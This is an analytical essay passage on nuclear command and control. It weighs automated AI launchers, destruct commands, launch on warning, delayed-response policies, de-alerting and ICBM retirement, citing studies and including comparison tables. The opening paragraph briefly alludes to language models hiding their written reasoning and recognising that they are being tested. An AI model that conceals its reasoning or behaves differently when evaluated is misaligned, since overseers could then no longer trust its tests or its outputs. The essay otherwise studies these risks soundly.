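A military that wanted an automated launcher would probably not use a chatbot. It could build a narrow system that took readings directly from satellites and radars, had no adversary to outwit and gave one of two answers. Most of the errors Kelly and colleagues recorded came from misreading pictures, which such a system might never have to do. It would have no written reasoning to hide, and it might be unable to represent the idea that it was being tested. Payne's escalation rates are almost no guide to how it would behave.

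Petrov doubted a five-missile attack because of general knowledge about war that the warning system lacked, and the narrower design would lack it too. Designers could program a launcher to ignore attacks that small, but then an attacker who learned of the rule could begin with five missiles. Giving the system more general knowledge would make it more like the models that behave so differently from one setting to another.

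Whatever the design of an automated launcher, there are no real attacks to learn from, the system can be deceived, and a very low error rate cannot be proven. A simple rule-based launcher avoids the problem of unreadable reasoning, but it depends on its designers having foreseen every situation that matters.

The tests of language models are more relevant to the advice that reaches leaders. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, that it has used AI to support planning and analysis for operations in Iran, and that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat". If general-purpose models come to influence a launch decision, they will probably do so first through an intelligence summary or a list of options.

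### Replies to the case against

Defenders of automation can fairly answer that people make mistakes too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models got, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three out of four people could solve. People are also tired at three in the morning, and President Carter seems to have readily ordered retaliation in exercises. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to their scenarios, so their study cannot show that people would be more consistent.

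But the same evidence is a reason to use people and machines together. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on logic and arithmetic, where models were strongest, and best on the visual questions that models did worst on. When two judges tend to make different mistakes, requiring both to agree before a launch prevents more false launches than relying on either one alone. Requiring agreement would also make a failure to retaliate more likely, so it suits a country whose submarines can retaliate later.

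A more hopeful reply is that AI could make early warning more accurate and give leaders more time. Schwartz and Horowitz list this among the main arguments of optimists about AI in nuclear forces, along with using AI to search a country's own command system for weaknesses. This would be valuable if it worked, but it supports using AI to detect attacks. It weakens the case for letting AI order the launch, since leaders with better information and more time have less need to delegate.

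Leaders rarely hand over control of anything as important as a nuclear launch, and most nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control in some form. Some analysts conclude that the debate is unnecessary because no government would give up the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz agree that most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch, but they can imagine exceptions. A government might do so if it feared that a stronger enemy would kill its leaders, if AI had made conventional war so fast that defeat could come suddenly, or if it was losing and wanted its nuclear threats taken seriously. An autocrat who distrusted the army might also prefer a machine to officers. Fear of losing its leaders led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a largely automated launch system.

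If hardly any government wants an automated launcher, governments should lose little by banning it. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding agreement that each member would also write into its own law, though they admit that checking compliance might be impossible. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this difficulty with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement could show whether a launch system waits for a human order, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors left.

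### Whether a destruct command would make delegation acceptable

Letting AI decide a launch might seem acceptable if people could still stop the missiles with a destruct command.

The ability to destroy missiles in flight would answer part of the case against delegation, but it would also remove one of the reasons for delegating. An automated threat is more believable because nobody can call it off. If a leader could still destroy the missiles, an opponent who knew this could demand that the leader do so. Keeping the destruct command secret would preserve the threat, but the target country would not know to watch for the missiles' destruction and might fire back.

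The destruct command fits the other two reasons better. It would let a machine launch quickly while leaving people some time to correct it, and if an attack had killed the leaders, the missiles would continue to their targets. But the same command would also help a human decision-maker, so a fair comparison has to assume that both the human and the machine have it.

Suppose that a machine replaces the president in the earlier example of convincing false alarms, and that the command again stops 90 percent of mistaken launches.

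| Who decides | Share of convincing false alarms that lead to a launch | Share in which missiles reach their targets |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious president, no destruct command | 2% | 2% |
| The same president with a destruct command | 30% | 3% |
| Hasty president with a destruct command | 90% | 9% |
| Machine that accepts every such alarm, with a destruct command | 100% | 10% |
| Machine that rejects 80% of them, with a destruct command | 20% | 2% |

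In this example, the machine would have to reject four out of five false alarms that had already passed the system's other checks to match a cautious president with no destruct command. It would compare better with a hasty president. But there is no known way to show that a machine can do this, because there have been so few convincing false alarms to test it on. If the machine launched at minute 5, the destruct command would also stop far fewer than 90 percent of its mistaken launches.

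A launcher that needs a destruct command is not necessarily too untrustworthy to use, although some opponents of delegation might argue that it is. Test ranges put destruct systems on rockets they expect to work, and a backup is often good engineering. How much to rely on a backup depends on the harm done if it fails too. If the destruct system fails, a test rocket may crash somewhere dangerous, but a nuclear missile's warhead explodes on a country that had not attacked. If a launcher is acceptable only because of the destruct command, that command becomes the main protection against nuclear war, even though it has only minutes to work and the other side may fire before it does.

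A government that had already automated its launches would be safer with a destruct command, but this does not show that the command justifies automating them. Automating launches is most tempting for a state that has few missiles at sea and fears a surprise attack on its capital. The Soviet leadership feared such an attack and still kept a human crew in Perimeter. Such a crew can retaliate after the leaders are dead, but it can also refuse to launch if the evidence looks wrong, before any missile leaves its silo.

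## Removing the time pressure instead

Automated launches and destruct commands are both ways to cope with a shortage of time, but neither removes its cause. The deadline exists only because a state wants to launch its silo-based missiles before enemy warheads arrive. A state that could tolerate losing some of those missiles could wait for proof of an attack.

### How many missiles would survive

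Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp, writing in War on the Rocks, simulated Russian attacks on the 400 US missile silos, running each attack 10,000 times. They used published estimates of the accuracy of Russian missiles and the hardness of the silos, meaning the blast pressure needed to destroy them. In 1983, Scientific American put the hardness of Minuteman silos at up to 2,000 pounds per square inch. The physicist Frank von Hippel wrote for the Arms Control Association that a Soviet warhead had to land within about 1,000 feet of such a silo to destroy it.

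Two assumptions favoured the attacker: every Russian missile and warhead worked, and no explosion disrupted other warheads arriving nearby. Even so, about 205 US missiles survived when Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, and about 102 survived when it fired all its deployed ballistic missiles, including those on submarines. In the larger attack, Russia aimed three warheads at each of 214 silos and four at each of the other 186, using 1,386 warheads to destroy about 298 missiles that carried one warhead each.

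The simulations give a margin of only nine missiles either way, but that reflects chance within the model, not errors in the estimates fed into it. Such estimates have been wrong before. *ICBM vulnerability*, an article in the *American Journal of Physics*, predicted that US silos would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s. A Soviet official's archive later showed that in 1991 Soviet missiles were not accurate enough to threaten the silos in the way Washington had feared. Uncertainty also works against the attacker, who cannot rehearse the attack. *How to Assess the Survivability of U.S. ICBMs* (Bennett, 1980) took these uncertainties into account and concluded that the Soviet Union would run a very high risk in any attack on the silos.

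Montoya and Kemp then asked whether the surviving missiles would be enough. They counted 126 Russian silos and 12 bases for mobile missiles, bombers and submarines. If each silo is one aim point, each base is two, and planners assign two warheads to every aim point, these targets require (126 + 24) × 2 = 300 warheads. That leaves 100 of the 400 US missiles for all other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, most of the 300 warheads would have nothing left to hit, and the 102 surviving missiles could cover the remaining targets.

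This works well only for an all-out attack. If Russia fired one warhead at each silo, it would keep many missiles in reserve. The United States could still do enormous damage with the about 1,000 warheads on its submarines, but waiting would have reduced the number of ICBMs it could use against the remaining Russian missiles from 400 to 205.

Montoya and Kemp also claim that launching on warning adds no deterrence. They argue that the United States would retaliate against a real attack either way, so the option makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. Their argument holds if Russian leaders are sure that someone would survive to order the retaliation and would go through with it.

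### The case for keeping the option

Adam Lowther, who had earlier proposed an AI "dead hand", and Derek Williams, an Air Force officer, answered them in War on the Rocks. They restated the argument that uncertainty over whether warheads would hit empty silos deters an attack. They also argued that as long as US missiles can launch at short notice, Russia would have to fire enough warheads to destroy nearly all of them at once. If the missiles could not launch for hours, Russia could attack in waves, using satellites to see which silos had survived and striking only those again.

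This is a good argument against disabling the missiles but a weak one against waiting. A missile that stays ready to fire can be launched once the first explosions confirm the attack, long before a second wave arrives. Lowther and Williams argue that only taking the missiles off alert would prove that the United States had given up launching on warning. But a president who refuses to act on warning alone is less likely to start a war by mistake, whether or not Moscow believes the policy is real. If Moscow doubts it, the uncertainty that Lowther and Williams value also remains.

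Their argument about the rest of the US force is stronger. Russia could use conventional cruise missiles to destroy submarines in port, bombers on the ground, radars and command centres, leaving its ICBMs free to attack the silos. They also feared that Russia would build beyond the limits of New START, the last treaty restricting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and so have enough warheads to destroy more silos. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Montoya and Kemp reply that the United States could bring the option back if its missiles did become vulnerable.

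Von Hippel started a similar dispute in 2024 when he wrote that the posture's main advantage was its low cost and its main disadvantage was the danger of accidental launch. In *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, Matthew Costlow (2024), an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, pointed out that missiles kept off alert would be cheap too. He argued that officials of both parties had kept the missiles on alert because an enemy might use thousands of warheads against them and gain nothing. He also rejected von Hippel's statement that there was "not a single system" to deal with a mistaken or unauthorised launch. Each control centre can send an order that inhibits a launch, crews use locks and safing pins, and the Air Force studies how someone might cause an unauthorised launch so that it can fix the weaknesses it finds.

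Costlow was right about unauthorised launches. In *The Author Responds*, von Hippel (2024) replied that he had meant an authorised but mistaken launch, though his own wording had invited the confusion. Costlow's safeguards do little to prevent a mistaken launch, because a crew with a valid order has no reason to inhibit the launch.

Von Hippel argued that if 1,000 warheads at sea were not enough to deter an attack, launching ICBMs on warning would not change that. He thinks the military keeps the option to cover its list of targets. General George Lee Butler, who led Strategic Command from 1992 to 1994, gave a similar account. His command had to be able to destroy 80 percent of an enemy's nuclear forces, and it could not guarantee this if the president waited until after an attack to respond. It therefore built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards an early launch. This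 motive may weaken if the Pentagon's new guidance gives less priority to destroying enemy nuclear forces, as the Arms Control Association expects.

### Riding out an attack or ordering a delayed response

The simplest remedy is to ride out an attack before retaliating. The United States' 2022 Nuclear Posture Review stated that the country "does not rely on" launch under attack and that its forces can withstand an initial strike. Military plans would have to change to reflect this. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, propose that the president require options in which US forces wait days or longer before retaliating, and that the military rehearse them. Some forces would stay on alert, but only to give the president time to confirm an attack, its size and its origin.

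By Montoya and Kemp's figures, the United States would lose between 195 and 298 ICBMs if it rode out a Russian attack. A more serious problem is that the order to retaliate would have to pass through a damaged command system, and everyone authorized to give it might be dead.

"Decide under attack" is meant to deal with that problem. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD and served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019) that a president who is unsure about a warning should be able to order a response that begins a few hours later. Submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving ICBMs would carry it out. The president would cancel the order before any missile had left if the warning proved false, but the order would stand if a real attack killed the president.

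| President's choice | If the attack is real | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Retaliation with nearly all forces | Nuclear war by mistake |
| Do nothing yet | Retaliation only if someone with authority survives and can reach the forces | No launch |
| Order a delayed response | Retaliation hours later, without most of the ICBMs | No launch, if someone with authority can cancel the order |

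A mistaken war would then require a false warning, a launch order and a failure to cancel that order. Cancellation could fail if the whole command system were lost, or if the president were suddenly incapacitated with no successor at hand. Winnefeld considers this combination extremely unlikely.

He would be right if the events were independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a convincing false alarm comes once a century, the president always responds with a delayed order, and one order in 10,000 cannot be cancelled. A mistaken launch would then occur about once in a million years. But if 1 percent of false alarms had a cause that also blocked cancellation, it would occur about once in 10,000 years. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) describe such a case in *Prove It Before You Use It*. An attacker fakes a warning on several systems and then disrupts communications. They answer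 that after a false alarm the other communication routes would still be intact, and that the delay would leave time to use them. Making the order also depend on confirmed nuclear explosions would remove much of the remaining danger.

Falcone and colleagues recommend the delay partly because of machine learning in early warning. In their fictional example, a sergeant has less than two minutes to assess an alert and can no longer see the raw data behind it. The software might also misclassify a new North Korean missile because it was trained too narrowly on Russian and Chinese ones. With a delayed response, the sergeant could report the alert and keep checking it.

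They want this policy to replace launch under attack, whereas Winnefeld would still let a president who was certain of an attack launch at once. His version gives less protection against a false warning as convincing as the one in November 1979, because a president could be certain of an attack that wasn't happening.

### Delays built into the missiles

De-alerting makes a fast launch physically impossible, whereas a change of policy is easy to reverse and invisible from outside. Brown and Lewis list several methods, from pinning open a safety switch in each silo to removing the guidance units or storing the warheads elsewhere. In 1997, Garwin suggested covering the silos with 20 metres of earth, which bulldozers would need hours to clear. Sensors would report every minute or so that the mounds were undisturbed. Their signals would use the authentication methods developed for monitoring the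 nuclear test ban, so that the missiles' owner could not fake them.

US officials have mostly opposed de-alerting. The Obama administration's 2010 review concluded that in a crisis an enemy might attack before the United States had finished making its missiles ready again. Garwin saw the same difficulty, that neither country will agree to disable its missiles if one expects to restore its own first. His sensors would detect when the digging began, but they could not stop a race to restore the missiles once it started. Brown and Lewis therefore prefer to change the war plans rather than the hardware.

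Garwin also proposed monitors for silos that stay on alert, which would not delay a launch. A device on each US silo lid would signal every minute or so that the lid had not moved. If Russian satellites appeared to detect launches from Montana while the monitors there showed no movement, Russian officers would have good reason to doubt the satellites. The monitors would not help with a false alarm about missiles from submarines, which stay hidden by not transmitting. Russian operators thought they might be seeing a submarine-launched missile in 1995. A broken communications link might also look like lids opening.

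Garwin also suggested giving Russia the data from US warning satellites. In 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange warning data and to consider a joint centre for the exchange. The centre never opened, and the Obama administration had little success reviving it. Prospects for cooperation are no better now. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. Even with an agreement, a government that feared an American attack might not trust American data showing that none was under way.

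### Retiring the silo-based missiles

A country without silo-based missiles has little reason to launch on warning. Doing without them is also an old idea. In a paper for Congress, the Congressional Research Service (1981) discussed nine answers to the vulnerability of ICBMs, including launching them on warning and relying only on bombers and submarines.

In 1994, the Pentagon official Ashton Carter asked colleagues to consider eliminating the ICBMs, but he gave up after a group of generals reprimanded him. William Perry, defense secretary under President Clinton, later became a leading advocate of eliminating them. Von Hippel supports the idea because decades of attempts to change the Pentagon's priorities have failed. He thinks Congress is most willing to cancel a programme when its costs and delays run out of control, as they have with Sentinel, the Minuteman's replacement. Sentinel's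 estimated cost rose from $78 billion in 2020 to $141 billion in 2025, according to Steve Fetter's *Forced Into the Right Decision?* (2026). Fetter argues that extending the Minuteman's life would have been much cheaper.

So far the cost has not turned the government against silos. The Pentagon revoked a key development approval because of the overrun, but the Pentagon expected to make a new decision by the end of 2026, and the Air Force plans to deploy the missile in the early 2030s (Losey, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, 2026). The Air Force may also buy land for 120 new silos (Hadley, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, 2026).

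Retiring the ICBMs would also have strategic drawbacks. An attacker has to use hundreds of warheads to destroy the silos, and ICBMs provide a backup if the submarines' missiles develop a technical fault or submarines become easier to find. But these benefits do not require launching on warning. Silos absorb an attacker's warheads whether or not their missiles have been launched. A less drastic step than retirement is to make each silo a less valuable target, as the United States did after 2010 by cutting the Minuteman's load from three warheads to one.

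### Why Russia faces a harder choice

The argument for waiting is strongest for a country whose submarines would survive, but Russia has traditionally kept few at sea. Its silos also face more accurate weapons. According to von Hippel, the American MX and Trident II missiles of 1986 and 1990 exposed the Soviet Union to the danger that the United States had feared for itself, and the Soviet Union and later Russia responded by putting many ICBMs on mobile launchers.

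*No Winning Moves* (Montoya, 2021) simulated Russian retaliation with whatever weapons survived a US first strike. Russia caused 69.86 million American casualties when it had strategic warning of the attack, and 7.76 million when it did not. This suggests that a surprise attack would destroy most of Russia's ability to retaliate, which is a strong reason to want missiles in the air before the warheads land. The comparison does not measure launch on warning directly, because strategic warning comes before the enemy fires. Russian leaders might still consider the smaller retaliation enough to deter Washington, but they could not be as relaxed about waiting as American leaders.

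Garwin concluded that the United States could take its own missiles off alert without making its force as a whole vulnerable, while Russia could not. He also argued that it is usually cheaper to make a country's forces safer by changing the forces that threaten them. On this view, the United States could reduce the danger of a mistaken Russian launch by making its own missiles visibly unable to strike first. Garwin thought Russia could stop relying on launch on warning for its silos only if US missiles were demonstrably unable to fire for some hours. He doubted Washington would accept this politically.

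### Reviewing the whole system for faults

Governments can look for weaknesses without changing their posture. A fail-safe review is a periodic examination of a country's nuclear weapons and the systems around them, meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. The United States ran one in the early 1990s. Congress required another in its defence act for 2022, and the reviewers finished it in 2024, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, campaigned for the review and has since held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

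NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that such reviews now have to cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement stays central. Those assumptions may fail for AI used in intelligence, targeting or advice, even when a person gives the final order. A review could find a hidden source of common-cause failure, such as a satellite that both the warning system and the destruct link depend on. But it would not give the president more time, and outsiders would have to trust that the government had acted on secret findings.

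### How the remedies compare with a destruct command

| Remedy | Wrong launches it can prevent | Can one state adopt it alone? | Can the other side verify it? | Does it lessen the pull towards automation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruct command | Accidental, unauthorised and mistaken, if the code arrives in time | Yes | Only when it destroys a missile visibly | No, and it may increase it |
| Riding out an attack | Mistaken | Yes, but at a higher price for Russia | No | Yes, where speed is the motive |
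| Decide under attack | Mistaken, if the president chooses the delay | Yes, but at a higher price for Russia | No | Yes, and it partly answers the fear of losing the leaders |
| Earth over the silos | All three, for those missiles | The United States could; Russia would become more vulnerable | Yes, with sensors | Yes, until a crisis starts a race to dig |
| Silo-lid monitors | Mistaken launches by the other side | Yes | Yes | Slightly, for the other side |
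| Shared warning data | Mistaken | No | Partly, by comparing it with other sensors | Slightly |
| Retiring silo-based missiles | All three, for those missiles | The United States could; Russia would lose much more | Yes | Yes, where speed is the motive |
| Fail-safe review | Reduces all three | Yes | No | Only if the government acts on its warnings |

A destruct command is the only one of these measures that still works after launch, so it is useful against accidental and unauthorised launches even in a country that never launches on warning. Waiting is better against mistaken launches, because the president has hours to decide instead of 14 to 19 minutes and the other side sees no missiles that it might respond to.

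Waiting would also make a destruct command easier to accept. If leaders launched only after confirmed explosions, they could send Frankel's disable code with the launch order, so an enemy could not use stolen destruct codes against the retaliation. The policy would also rule out launching on a doubtful warning, which a president might otherwise be tempted to do knowing the missiles could be destroyed in flight.

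More time also makes it safer to use AI in early warning. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reject false missile tracks, and suggests using AI to recognise faulty sensors. Officers could check the output of such tools if they had hours, but would mostly have to accept it if they had two minutes.

But waiting removes only one of the motives for automating a launch. A government that expects an attack to kill its leaders still needs a person or a machine to order the retaliation, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. A delayed order works only if the president has time to give it. If a submarine's missile destroys the capital within five or ten minutes, the government must again rely on either a machine or officers with authority delegated in advance, though the officers could spend hours establishing what had happened.
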